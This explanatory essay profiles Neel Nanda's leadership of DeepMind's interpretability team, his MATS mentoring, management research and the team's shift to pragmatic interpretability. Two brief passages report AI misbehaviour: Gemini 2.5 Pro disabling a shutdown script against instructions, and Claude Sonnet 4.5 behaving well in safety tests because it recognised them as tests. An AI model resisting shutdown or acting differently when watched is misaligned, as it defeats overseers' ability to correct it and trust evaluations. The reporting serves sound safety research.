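# Neel Nanda on leading a research team young

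## How Nanda came to lead the team

Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Training produces these workings by adjusting billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Researchers can read the numbers but mostly do not know what they mean. On the podcast AXRP in early 2023, Nanda likened the work to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs.

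In 2025 Nanda gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work. The host, Rob Wiblin, recorded it in July, and 80,000 Hours published it in two parts in September. The first part is about the science. The second is mostly about careers, and in it Nanda, then 26, explained that he had come to run the DeepMind team more or less by accident. He also talked briefly about supervising researchers. He spent less than two and a half minutes directly on how a supervisor adds value, in a recording of more than an hour and forty minutes, and he did not present his remarks as a theory of management.

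Nanda has done most of his supervising through MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors for about three months. It began as a programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and was therefore once called SERI MATS. Participants, whom Nanda calls scholars and MATS now also calls fellows, carry out a research project under a mentor and attend seminars and workshops. Mentors choose their own scholars. Nanda chooses his in two stages, an exploration phase and then a research phase, both with a stipend, and most people who enter the first do not reach the second. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, he writes that five of those who stopped after exploration in the programme's eighth round still found other mentors in MATS, and that he helped eight to ten write papers from their short projects.

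### From mathematics to DeepMind

Nanda met the arguments about AI risk at about 14, by way of a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, found them reasonable, and by his own account did nothing about them for years. He studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, graduating in 2020, and spent his summers as an intern at trading firms. He had a job offer from one of them, Jane Street, and a plan to take a master's degree first, which the pandemic made less attractive. An advising call with 80,000 Hours left him annoyed, because the adviser kept telling him to work on AI safety. It also put him in touch with people who did such work for a living, and he found them sane and their research intelligible. (The organisation that interviewed him in 2025 therefore has a small part in the story he told it.)

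Nanda took a year to find out whether the field suited him. In a 2023 podcast, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he described doing three internships back to back: mathematical theory at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, fairness and robustness at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He did not much enjoy any of them, but he finished the year convinced that the problem was real and that he could be of some use.

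Then Chris Olah, whom Nanda credits with founding the field, offered him a job at the AI company Anthropic. Nanda was about the fourth person to join its interpretability team, which had more than 25 members by 2025. He contributed to two early papers on how language models process text. Olah also approved of one of his ideas, which eased some of Nanda's doubts about whether he could do research at all.

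The doubts went away only after he had left Anthropic and was working on his own. He trained a very small network to do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock), a task from an earlier paper by other researchers, and worked out from the network's internal numbers how it got its answers. The network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, so it added two numbers by combining two rotations. Nanda had started without knowing what he would find. He told The Inside View that this was the first research he felt he had properly led, and that before it he could always credit somebody else. Leading a project on his own was still very different from leading a team.

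Nanda has no doctorate. When Wiblin asked how he had got so far so early, he joked that the most important thing was not having wasted five years on a PhD. Later in the interview, he gave a more balanced view of what a PhD is good for.

Nanda joined DeepMind's language model interpretability team around February 2023. He expected to be an individual contributor, someone who does research or engineering and doesn't manage anyone.

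### The handover

A few months after Nanda arrived, the team's lead decided to step down, which Nanda had not expected. He told 80,000 Hours that he "kind of ended up stepping into their place" over the following months, without knowing whether he would be any good at it. In the interview, he did not name the previous lead, say why they stepped down, or describe any formal selection.

The change was about two years old by 2025, though Nanda's wording that year ("in the months since") could suggest it had just happened. In his Inside View conversation, which a joking aside dates to 3 August 2023, he mentioned that he was trying to work out how to take on more of a leading role in the DeepMind team. The host still introduced him as a research engineer. The Inside View released the recording on 21 September. The change was therefore under way by the summer of 2023, roughly six months after he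 joined, which fits his "few months" well enough. It is harder to say when it was complete, since he seems to have grown into the role gradually.

Nanda was about 24 when he began leading the team. He was 26 on 21 July 2025, the day of the 80,000 Hours recording, and so 24 on the same day in 2023.

Nanda was already supervising researchers before he joined DeepMind, although Wiblin's written summary of the episode describes him as stepping up "despite having no management experience". The summary is probably right in a narrow sense, because nothing in Nanda's earlier career looks like the job of a people manager, who is responsible for the hiring, development and performance of the people who report to them. But the call for applications to the *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, with a deadline of 24 October 2022, lists him as one of 17 mentors. One of the people he supervised that winter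 was Wes Gurnee. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, they worked on methods for separating out the concepts that a network stores on top of one another, and Gurnee later joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

By August 2023 Nanda was mentoring nine people at once and had been mentoring for most of a year, all in his spare time. He told The Inside View that mentoring had been teaching him how to advise research, generate ideas for other people and lead a team, and that he thought it had left him in a much better position to take on more at DeepMind. Before that, he had given revision lectures and workshops as a student, which his website still lists.

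When Nanda took over the team, he had already spent most of a year practising a large part of the job, in a setting where a project that went badly would have wasted a few months of a few people's time. He was untested as a manager inside a company, but as a research supervisor he was about as well tested as a 24-year-old is likely to be. Short versions of his story leave this out, and so make it look like evidence that a young researcher can take over a team without preparation and do fine.

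The size of the field also mattered. In the summer of 2023 Nanda put the number of people working on mechanistic interpretability at 30 to 50. He told Wiblin that in a small, fast-growing field a person can become one of the most experienced people very quickly, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. This was a large part of what he meant when he called his success "mostly luck". Mechanistic interpretability had no queue of people with 15 years in the subject ready to replace a team lead who resigned, as an older discipline would. Someone who had worked under Olah and then published a well-known result of his own was already a veteran.

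### The job in 2025, and since

At the time of the interview, Nanda had been in the field for about four years, roughly two and a half of them at DeepMind. Wiblin said Nanda's team had about eight people. It is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, a larger group that works on severe harms from advanced AI. Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, leads the group. A 2025 recruitment notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, lists mechanistic interpretability under the group's alignment theme. Nanda mentioned in the first part of the interview with 80,000 Hours that Been Kim runs another interpretability team at DeepMind.

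Nanda is both a research lead, who decides what a group of researchers works on and answers for the result, and a people manager. His management work includes hiring, and he persuaded Josh Engels to leave a PhD a few years early to join the team. He said that the safety researchers have a good deal of freedom to choose their own problems, while a few senior people do much of the work of winning over the rest of a very large company. He singled out Shah as especially effective at this. The job was probably easier to take on at 24 than the title suggests, because Nanda had a small team to direct, in a subject he knew as well as almost anyone, and an experienced manager who dealt with most of the company's politics.

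He was also handing some of the leadership to others. A newer team had started building interpretability tools for the models Google's customers use. When Wiblin asked about it, Nanda credited Arthur Conmy, one of his former MATS scholars, whom he called "the one actually running our team".

Nanda had also mentored about 50 people outside DeepMind in total by mid-2025, a much larger group than his team there. They do not report to him as his staff do. Wiblin counted seven who had gone on to frontier AI companies and several more in government or regulatory roles. That is impressive, but it is unclear how much was Nanda's doing, since he picks his scholars from a strong pool and some would have got there without him. DeepMind seems content with his outside mentoring. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, wrote that they encourage members of their group who value outside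 research to advise on it, partly as an investment in the field.

Nanda still leads the team. Shah and Farquhar (2026) name him as team lead for language model interpretability in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. His MATS mentor page, *Neel Nanda*, lists him as a senior research scientist who has worked with around 60 scholars.

The team has changed direction under Nanda. It had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate concepts that a person can read. When the team tried them on practical tasks, the results were mostly disappointing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues explained that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Shah and Farquhar believe the change significantly influenced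 interpretability research elsewhere. They are judging their own group, so their view deserves somewhat less weight, but Anthropic's team has since made a similar move, which Lindsey (2026) reported in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Nanda said in the interview that his leadership had "gone reasonably well". Wiblin did not press him on this, and the interview includes no views from people who have worked for him. Nanda has held the post for three years, and his manager publicly endorses a large change of course he made. Both facts give some independent support to his assessment, but they are weaker evidence of what it is like to be on the team.

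### What he says about managing

Nanda told Wiblin that he finds managing and supervising people really fun, that many researchers do it only grudgingly, and that he seems to be pretty good at it. In 2023 he had partly explained this by saying that he is unusually extroverted and can spend his evenings talking to nine mentees about their projects without finding it a burden.

His other reason is that he thinks he can have far more impact by making 10 to 20 other researchers better at their work than by doing his own research. He did not say how he arrived at this comparison, or how much better he makes them. The number is larger than his team, so he must be counting scholars as well as staff. The claim depends on his being able to help each person a lot in very little time, and in his account of supervision he tries to explain how that is possible.

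When Wiblin asked for one piece of advice that listeners should remember, Nanda said "you can just do things". He gave several examples, including a month of daily blog posts and an unedited three-hour video of him reading a paper aloud, and ended with the DeepMind job. He concluded from the job that people should say yes to opportunities, even frightening ones, as long as little is lost if they go badly.

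That advice is about opportunities in general, and the one that came to him happened to be leading a team. He doesn't tell young researchers in general to become managers in the interview. He said that most of the people who improve safety at DeepMind do so through good research and engineering, and he appealed for engineers who could speed up other people's work. He also warned listeners to take his career advice with "a mountain of salt", because different people need to hear different things and he easily slips into assuming that everyone thinks as he does. The warning applies especially to his remarks on managing, because he enjoyed the work from the start.

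## The case for accepting leadership before feeling ready

Nanda gave his advice to say yes in a few sentences at the end of a long interview. He was not trying to prove that young researchers should lead teams, and some of the steps needed for that conclusion are missing. With the gaps filled, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Managing people is a different skill from doing research, so being a senior researcher is weak evidence of being ready to lead.
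2. Doing unfamiliar things is itself a skill, and it improves with practice.
3. In a small, fast-growing field, a person can become one of the most experienced people within a few years.
4. Little is lost if it goes badly, because a lead who does a poor job can step down and somebody else can take over.

If all of this is true, a young researcher who gets the offer should usually take it, ready or not.

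Nanda made only part of this argument himself. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called managing "a very different skill from being a good researcher", but he was telling people how to choose a supervisor and drew no conclusion about who is ready to become one. He said that doing things is a skill. Wiblin added in his summary that this skill improves with practice, which Nanda's example implies. Nanda did make the point about small fields. He also mentioned stepping down, but as the worst case in his own situation. He limited his general advice to cases where little is lost if things go badly, and he didn't say whether leading a team is usually one of them.

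The argument also depends on someone making the offer. Nanda uses the term "luck surface area" for how exposed a person is to good opportunities arising by chance. He recommends knowing a lot of people, getting involved in many things, and sometimes saying yes, so that people keep bringing new opportunities. Accepting one offer therefore makes later ones more likely. That is a weak reason to agree to lead a team, though, because a researcher can get the same reputation for saying yes by mentoring one student, and a lead with no free evenings has to turn most things down.

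### Do good researchers make good managers?

The best evidence that individual performance is a poor guide to how well someone will manage comes from sales. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Benson, Li and Shue tested the idea, made famous by a satirical 1969 book, that organisations promote people for being good at their current job and neglect whether they will be good at the next one. Their records covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, including 1,553 who became managers. They judged each manager by comparing how the same salespeople did under that manager and under others, so managers got no credit for inheriting a strong team.

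A worker who sold twice as much as another had a 32% higher chance of promotion in a given month. But among new managers, having twice the sales before promotion was associated with a 6.1% drop in the sales of each person they managed. The 6.1% figure is fairly uncertain, since it is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Among managers who took over a team they had not belonged to, the drop was slightly larger and the evidence for it somewhat stronger.

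This does not show that selling well makes a person manage badly, since a firm that promotes a weak seller has presumably seen something else in them. Benson and colleagues therefore also looked at people who were promoted only because their firm was promoting a lot of workers that month. The strong sellers in this group made worse managers than the weak ones, so the firms had been requiring less managerial potential of strong sellers. Benson and colleagues estimate that the average quality of the firms' managers would have been 30% higher if the firms had chosen purely for managerial potential. Experience of sharing sales with colleagues predicted good management, but the firms gave it no consistent weight. The firms may have knowingly accepted worse managers, because the hope of promotion makes people sell harder.

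Google's study of its own managers, Project Oxygen, gives milder support to the same point. According to Garvin's *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (2013), the company's engineers had long suspected that management did more harm than good. Analysts compared the best managers with the worst, using more than 10,000 observations from performance reviews and surveys, and identified eight habits of good managers. Technical expertise ranked last of the eight, although Google had been promoting people for it, according to the ABA Journal's *Google Statisticians Study Performance Reviews for Good Manager Skills*. Google's *Following the data* (2025) lists ten habits, with coaching first and technical skills eighth.

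Technical skill is still on the list. O'Reilly's *Effective Management Behaviors* notes that the study covered sales and administration as well as engineering. Most people in line to manage engineers at Google were probably strong engineers already, so technical skill could not do much to separate the good managers from the bad.

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, has spent years collecting evidence for the opposite view, that experts make the best leaders of experts. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), she followed 55 British universities and their 157 leaders through the national research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001. She measured each leader's scholarship by lifetime citations, adjusted for discipline. Leaders averaged 9.6 on this measure at the ten universities that gained the most top-rated departments, and 3.1 at the ten that gained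 the fewest. The link held from 1992 to 1996 and over the full nine years, but not from 1996 to 2001. Goodall also interviewed 26 university heads, who are not neutral on the question, and they told her that a scholar has more credibility with academics and understands the work better.

An economics department is closer in size to a research team. Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2017), in *Do Economics Departments Improve After They Appoint a Top Scholar as Chairperson?*, studied 169 heads of 58 American departments and measured each department's share of publications in leading journals. A rise of one standard deviation in the head's citations, starting from none, was associated with a later rise of about half a standard deviation in that share. The number of papers the head had written made no difference. Goodall and colleagues found no sign that top scholars were simply joining departments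 that were already improving, but they still warn against reading the result as cause and effect.

In their data, a head's experience had a positive net effect only from about two decades after the PhD. This is the only finding here that bears directly on seniority, and it counts against leading early, at least in economics.

Basketball coaches provide a test with small teams and clear results. Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2008) studied 15,000 professional games in *Why Do Leaders Matter?* and found that coaches who had been better players some 20 years earlier won more, and that the effect appeared within a year of hiring.

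How much of this applies to a research team depends on the part of the job. A research lead, unlike a sales manager, has to judge whether a subordinate's results are real, and also has to choose the problems. The sales and Google evidence is probably the better guide to hiring, coaching and looking after people. Goodall's is probably better for deciding what a group should work on, though even department heads do little of this, since professors mostly pick their own topics. The evidence on university presidents deserves little weight because they are so far from any single project. None of these studies covers anything like a 24-year-old leading a handful of people in a subject only a few years old, where nobody has two decades of experience.

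Research ability does not make someone a good people manager, but a research lead who lacks it will probably struggle. Treating research and management as separate skills also weakens the case for young leads as much as it strengthens it. If a long publication record is weak evidence of readiness to manage, so is a brilliant paper at 23, which is often the best credential a young researcher has. Experience supervising people would be better evidence, and Nanda had some when he took over his team, but most people that age do not.

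### Practice, and the size of the field

Nanda describes himself as a perfectionist who often avoids doing things because they might go wrong. He broke the habit by challenging himself to write a blog post every day for a month. He told 80,000 Hours that the challenge also led to much of the public writing that helped build his field, and to meeting his partner.

A month like this plausibly makes a person less afraid of starting things, but it is less clear that it helps them lead a team. A bad blog post takes up a day, and the writer can try again tomorrow. Nanda said elsewhere in the interview that a researcher may need months to find out whether a project was a good idea. A lead who chooses projects for several people will not find out any faster. People presumably get better at leading by doing it, but they learn slowly, and their mistakes affect their team in the meantime.

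The claim about small fields is stronger, because a candidate in a small field only has to be as good as the other people available. DeepMind had very few other people to choose from in 2023. A small field explains why the offer comes early, but it doesn't mean the new lead will do well.

The advantage also fades over time. By July 2025 Wiblin spoke of hundreds of people in mechanistic interpretability, up from a few dozen two years before. Someone with two years' experience is no longer a veteran there, though they might be in a newer subject.

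### Who pays if it goes badly

In Nanda's worst case, he leads the team badly, steps down, and DeepMind has to pick someone else. This leaves out the effect on the rest of the team. Earlier, he had told listeners that a manager's skill was incredibly important. He had heard of PhD supervisors who try to stop students graduating to keep their labour, and he said that the most famous supervisors are often the worst, partly because they have no time. He advised people to question a supervisor's current students before joining, and to stay away if the answers were bad. If bad managers are worth avoiding that carefully, the downside of leading badly is low mainly for the manager.

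Some of the harm from bad management shows up in measures of performance. Google employees who moved from the worst quarter of managers to the best did better work afterwards, according to the World Economic Forum's *The 9 habits of the best managers according to Google's HR boss* (2015). In a short article about their sales research, Benson and colleagues cite an estimate that the best bosses raise their subordinates' output by more than 10% relative to the worst. If that held for researchers, a team of eight that spent a year under a bad lead instead of a good one would lose about nine or ten months of one person's work. The real loss could easily be larger, because eight people can work hard for half a year on a badly chosen problem. A junior researcher on a short contract may then miss out on the paper they needed to get their next job.

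Stepping down is also harder than it sounds. The lead has to notice that things are going badly, which is difficult because results take months and the people who see the trouble earliest report to the person causing it. Then the lead has to give up a title that, as Benson and colleagues point out, brings status and looks good on a CV. The need for a successor is also a problem for the argument, because if a field is so short of experienced people that a 24-year-old is the best candidate, a replacement will be hard to find.

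At DeepMind, the downside was probably small. The previous lead had just stepped down and the team had carried on. Shah, as Nanda's manager, could have noticed a problem and acted. Google had also developed a twice-yearly survey in which employees rate their managers anonymously. A lead who failed could presumably have returned to research as an individual contributor.

Now suppose a researcher of the same age raises money for a new interpretability organisation and hires five people. Nobody above the founder sees the work from week to week. A board, if there is one, will know mostly what the founder tells it. The funders probably gave the money because of the founder, so if the founder stepped down, the organisation could close and the five employees would lose jobs that some had left a PhD to take. Benson and colleagues note that young companies face a similar difficulty when they decide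 whether to keep a founder in charge. In this case "you can always step down" is poor advice, unless the founder has arranged beforehand for someone to have the authority and ability to take over.

### Whether the advice generalises

Even where the downside is low, Nanda's success is weak evidence that saying yes usually works. He was on the podcast because his career had gone well. People who took over a team at 24, did it badly and went back to engineering are rarely interviewed at length, so listeners can't tell how many there are. Nanda was open about how much he owed to luck and timing, which listeners can't copy. They also can't copy Nanda's ability, which is cited in a comment that follows Wiblin's summary and mentions his two gold medals and a bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

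Wiblin said that the show had moved away from career advice, partly because advice that helps one person can harm another, and asked how much Nanda worried about this. Nanda agreed that it was a problem, at least for advice to a large audience, and explained which of his own advice he trusted. He was not trying to tell people how to be lucky, beyond describing what good opportunities look like. He had seen a decent number of people do research, though he had selected them and they all worked in one field. He was most confident in his advice about cold emails, because it mostly described how he reacts to the ones he gets.

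By that standard, his advice about accepting leadership should rank low. He has supervised dozens of researchers, but the interview describes him taking over a team only once.

Nanda tries to allow for differences between people by describing two opposite mistakes and recommending something in between. He warns that this only partly works, because people tend to think they need more of whatever they already do too much of. "You can just do things" is especially easy to misuse in this way. Confident people who already take on too much will welcome it. A perfectionist, for whom a month of daily blog posts might be exactly right, is likely to object, with some justification, that running a team is nothing like writing a blog.

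## How a supervisor adds value

Wiblin asked Nanda how he could help so many scholars much when he had at most a few hours a week for each. Nanda answered that research takes several skills. Some are slow to learn but quick to use, and a supervisor who has them can use them for people who don't have them yet.

### Lending research taste

How fast a skill improves depends a lot on how soon researchers find out whether they used it well. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours rough times for different parts of the work:

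| Part of the work | Time until the researcher knows how it went |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Minutes or hours |
| Understanding a concept | Hours |
| Designing an experiment | Days to weeks |
| Picking a direction within a project | Weeks, maybe months |
| Choosing the project | Months |

The slow parts mostly come under research taste, which means good intuition for high-level research decisions. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021) defined taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Nanda thinks this is too narrow, and in *My research process* he also includes a sense of whether a surprising result is an insight or a distraction, and of when to abandon a line of research.

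Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which needs a lot of good data. A programmer might find and fix a dozen mistakes in a day, but a researcher who finishes three projects a year learns only three times whether a project was worth choosing. Someone who has supervised 30 papers has seen many more outcomes, so supervising is probably one of the faster ways to acquire taste. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about taste at first, but to learn the skills that come faster and rely on a mentor for the rest. Those without a mentor can choose unambitious projects that they won't mind abandoning.

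The skills also differ in how long they take to use. Coding fills most of a junior researcher's week, and Nanda has no time to do it for them. He often doesn't read his scholars' code and hopes it isn't full of bugs. But in a few minutes he can tell a scholar that a question isn't worth three months of work, which the scholar might otherwise have needed those three months to find out.

Nanda told applicants in 2025 that his main role was to lend them his taste while they developed their own. He helps them with:

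- choosing a problem, and deciding which of several promising directions to follow;
- recognising a dead end and giving up on it;
- designing experiments that settle a question, and thinking of other explanations for the results;
- finding relevant papers and techniques, so that they don't redo old work;
- staying accountable, since some scholars like having a light-touch manager who checks on their progress and reassures them.

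An investigation by Nanda's DeepMind team shows how simple a good experiment can be. The researchers gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut it down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had explicitly asked it not to resist. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation, but after reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then complied every time. Almost anyone could have run this experiment, but it was hard to think of it before spending months on the model's internal workings.

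Arthur Conmy, who now mentors scholars, gives some support to this account. In MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he tells applicants that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to carry one out quickly. But he learned partly from Nanda, so their opinions are not fully independent.

A supervisor who doesn't read the code has to trust the results, and good judgement is of little use if those results are wrong. Nanda tries to select people who already work well on their own, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. AI coding tools, which he was already urging researchers to use in 2025, may reduce the time it takes to write experiments. Scholars would then reach difficult decisions sooner and need a supervisor's judgement more often.

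### The MATS system

Nanda's application task is a piece of research. In the 2025 round, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. About 32 people went on to a five-week online trial. They spent the first three weeks preparing part-time and the last two working full-time in pairs on a short project. Nanda chose about eight of them, mostly based on those projects, for 12 weeks of in-person research. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same numbers for the following round.

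The eight scholars work in pairs, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and answers some messages in between. The meetings take six hours a week, which he says he can fit into one evening. Over 12 weeks they take 72 hours, or 18 hours per paper. If each scholar works 40 hours a week, the eight spend 3,840 hours on the research, and Nanda's meeting time is 1.9% of that.

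The real figure is higher, because the 72 hours exclude messages, reading applications and running the trial. They also exclude extensions, which can last from three months to a year. Nanda admitted to Wiblin that he is not very good at getting people to move on, and so had about 16 scholars at the time.

Every hundred applicants together spend around 1,200 hours on the task, more than 16 times as long as Nanda spends in meetings with the scholars he keeps. He says he designed the task to be useful to people he turns down, and some of them have told him it persuaded them to pursue research. The median participant in the trial rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These reports are encouraging, but they come to Nanda from people who were hoping to work with him or had just done so.

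### When supervising repays the time

Whether supervision is worth it depends on what the supervisor could have done instead. A simple break-even rule, which is not Nanda's, puts the two side by side. Supervising wins when

N × g > s × p

Here N is the number of people supervised, g is the proportional gain in each person's output, s is the share of working time the supervisor gives up, and p is the supervisor's productivity as a multiple of a supervisee's. The left side is the extra work the group gets done, and the right side is the work the supervisor doesn't do.

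In Nanda's case N is 8, and he spends six hours of a 40-hour week on supervision, so s is 0.15. If he is only as productive as his scholars, so that p is 1, he needs to make each of them 1.9% more productive. If he is five times as productive, he needs to make each of them 9.4% more productive. That is a little over one week in a 12-week project, and one good suggestion to drop a dead end could save a scholar that much time. Even if work outside meetings doubled his hours, he would need to save each scholar only a little over two weeks.

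Full-time managers must add much more to satisfy the rule. Someone who gives up all their own research to manage eight people must make each of them 12.5% more productive if p is 1, and 62.5% more productive if p is 5. So a brilliant researcher can have good reason to mentor a group one evening a week but little reason to manage it full-time.

Five people's ordinary results often can't replace one person's excellent ones, though the reasoning above assumes they can. The gain also has to be measured against what the scholars would have done without Nanda, and people this good could often have found another mentor. If the supervisor talks the group into working on a bad problem, g can be negative.

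### What a boss is worth

Measuring g for researchers would be difficult, since nobody agrees on how to count research output, but economists have measured it in simpler jobs. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2014) used records from a large service company where a computer timed employees as they handled routine customer transactions, about ten an hour. The records covered 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between 2006 and 2010. Workers changed bosses often, for reasons that seemed to have little to do with how good they were, so Lazear and colleagues could compare the same workers under different bosses.

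"The Value of Bosses" found that replacing a boss at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised a nine-person team's output by about 12%, slightly more than adding a tenth worker would have. Workers were also less likely to leave the company under better bosses.

Lazear and colleagues also estimated that the average boss contributed 1.75 times as much output as the average worker, but this figure deserves less trust. Every team had a boss, so they couldn't measure what a team would produce without one. As a baseline, they assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile was worth as much as a worker at the 90th, because otherwise the company would have been better off keeping that person as a worker. The estimate therefore assumes that bosses are worth more than most workers, so it can't be used as evidence that supervising is worth more than doing the work.

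The better-supported figure, 12%, is above the 9.4% that Nanda would need with p at 5. The comparison is loose, though. The study compares good bosses with bad ones, while Nanda's scholars would otherwise have had a different mentor or none. A full-time boss with nine workers also has more than four hours a week for each of them, while Nanda has 45 minutes. On the other hand, the bosses in the study mainly taught and motivated people rather than assigning tasks, whereas Nanda's main contribution is helping to decide what people work on. A researcher can lose half a year to a poor choice of project, but a worker at the service company couldn't lose that much time by choosing the wrong customer. Supervisors therefore probably have a larger effect in research than in routine work, whether good or bad.

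The effect of a particular boss also faded, with about 35% remaining after six months and 26% after a year. Lazear and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from teaching and how much from motivation, and any skill that all bosses taught equally well would not have shown up in their comparison. If research taste lasts longer than that, much of the benefit of Nanda's supervision will come after the scholars leave, so the break-even rule, which counts only the 12 weeks, will understate the total.

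### Results, and how much selection explains

By the summer of 2025, Nanda counted more than 30 MATS papers that he had supervised in three years, and 15 papers at top conferences. He said all his recent scholars had published as joint first authors at a leading machine learning conference. Seven of his former scholars are at frontier AI companies, and two others lead research teams at the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

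Selection could explain much of this. Anyone who reaches the research phase has already done well on a long research task and then beaten about three-quarters of a strong group in a two-week project.

Roughly a third or more of the people Nanda turned down after the trial in the eighth round still wrote papers with some help from him, without the 12 weeks of meetings. Conmy says he will interview people whom Nanda doesn't take, so at least one other mentor thinks reaching the trial is a good sign. Both facts suggest that much of the participants' success comes from selection. A better test would compare the people who only just made the final eight with those who only just missed, since the two groups should be almost equally able, but Nanda's published totals do not separate them.

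Some evidence suggests otherwise. In the same round, five of the eight scholars had little experience of mechanistic interpretability when they started, and Nanda reported that they were doing very well halfway through. Prior knowledge of the field can't explain their success, though they may have been quick learners. Conmy and Josh Engels, by contrast, each had several strong papers before they worked with him, and according to Nanda they say he still added a fair amount. He later hired both, so they have reason to speak well of him.

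Selection effects weaken the case that Nanda is a skilled supervisor more than the case that supervising is worth his time. If nine-tenths of his scholars' success came from their own ability, the remaining tenth could still be enough to justify six hours a week of supervision. Finding capable people whom other employers have overlooked is also valuable, but a person can be good at that without being good at supervising.

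Nanda also reports that past scholars find him good at picking holes in their results, coming up with ideas and keeping them motivated, but that he expects them to work independently and can be fairly blunt. With 45 minutes per person, he has little time for gentle hints. His style probably suits confident people who want to know quickly what is wrong with their work. Someone who needs help every day, or who takes a week to recover from harsh criticism, would get much less out of it. Nanda warned applicants that the unstructured trial works badly for some people and that the competition can be very stressful. His record is therefore much better evidence of how he supervises independent researchers than of how he would manage anyone else.

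### Delegating, and deciding what to stop

A team lead can also save time by letting somebody else lead. Conmy took part in MATS in 2023, joined DeepMind the same year, and was running the applied interpretability group by 2025. MATS credits him as one of the core engineers who first added probes to the deployed Gemini models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to detect a harmful request. Conmy's website lists a 2026 paper on making such probes ready for use in products, with his name last, after Nanda's and Shah's. The last place usually goes to the senior person on a project, so it seems Nanda really did hand over leadership of the work.

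Conmy has since left DeepMind, and MATS now lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic. He probably moved in June 2026 or later, because his own website still had him at DeepMind when he updated its list of papers on 2 June. By then he described his work at DeepMind as post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A lead who develops people well has to expect to lose some of them. Such a loss hurts the team, but AI safety still has an experienced researcher who can train others elsewhere.

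Nanda's most important decision as lead was about what to stop doing. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a network's internal activity using only a few concepts at a time. Accuracy improved, but Nanda and his colleagues later admitted that they didn't know how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would let anyone do.

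The team learned more when it tried autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built from an autoencoder's concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part the classifier didn't. Autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but the team cut back the work because it judged that the benefits didn't justify so much effort.

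In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after he announced the change, Nanda (2025) explained it with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appeared to behave perfectly in safety tests, largely because it could recognize them as tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened this awareness by subtracting a single pattern from the model's internal activity, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite all the work that had gone into them.

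The team's new rules mostly help researchers find out sooner when something isn't working. Researchers choose a proxy task, which is measurable on current models and stands in for the real goal. They aim to know within two weeks whether a direction shows any promise, and drop it if it doesn't. Anyone exploring more freely should set a time limit, talk to someone outside the project when it runs out, and extend it no more than once. These rules speed up feedback on the decisions that are slowest to learn, so they should help junior researchers develop taste and keep them from wasting months. Nanda and his colleagues accept that people with a strong record of following their curiosity may not need such tight limits.

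One critic of the change replied to the announcement by arguing that nobody could have predicted the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain beforehand how their theories would be useful. Nanda and his colleagues concede that this might be right, and that members of their own team disagree about how much open-ended research to do. They want part of the field to continue with it, but argue that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about how much would be enough.

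The episode also shows the limits of sharing research taste. Although Nanda had supervised dozens of projects, his team spent much of a year on work it later thought it had handled badly. In their acknowledgements, Nanda and his colleagues thank Rohin Shah for being right about many of these points well before they were. Shah had discussed the subject with them for years, so they apparently had better judgement available than they used. A supervisor can easily offer taste but still has to persuade the other person, and an experienced team lead is probably harder to persuade than a scholar in the third week of a first project.

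## What a lead gives up, and the shortage of leads

Nanda has said very little about what he gives up by leading a team. He did not tell 80,000 Hours how much of his own research he had stopped doing, or whether he missed it. The closest he comes to complaining is a joke on his MATS mentor page that he has spent "far too much time having MATS scholars", and he says in the same sentence that he is excited to take on more. He enjoys supervising and thinks it a better use of his time, so he may not feel he has given up much. Many researchers would feel they had, and his remarks on other subjects give some idea of what a lead gives up.

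### The costs of leaving hands-on work

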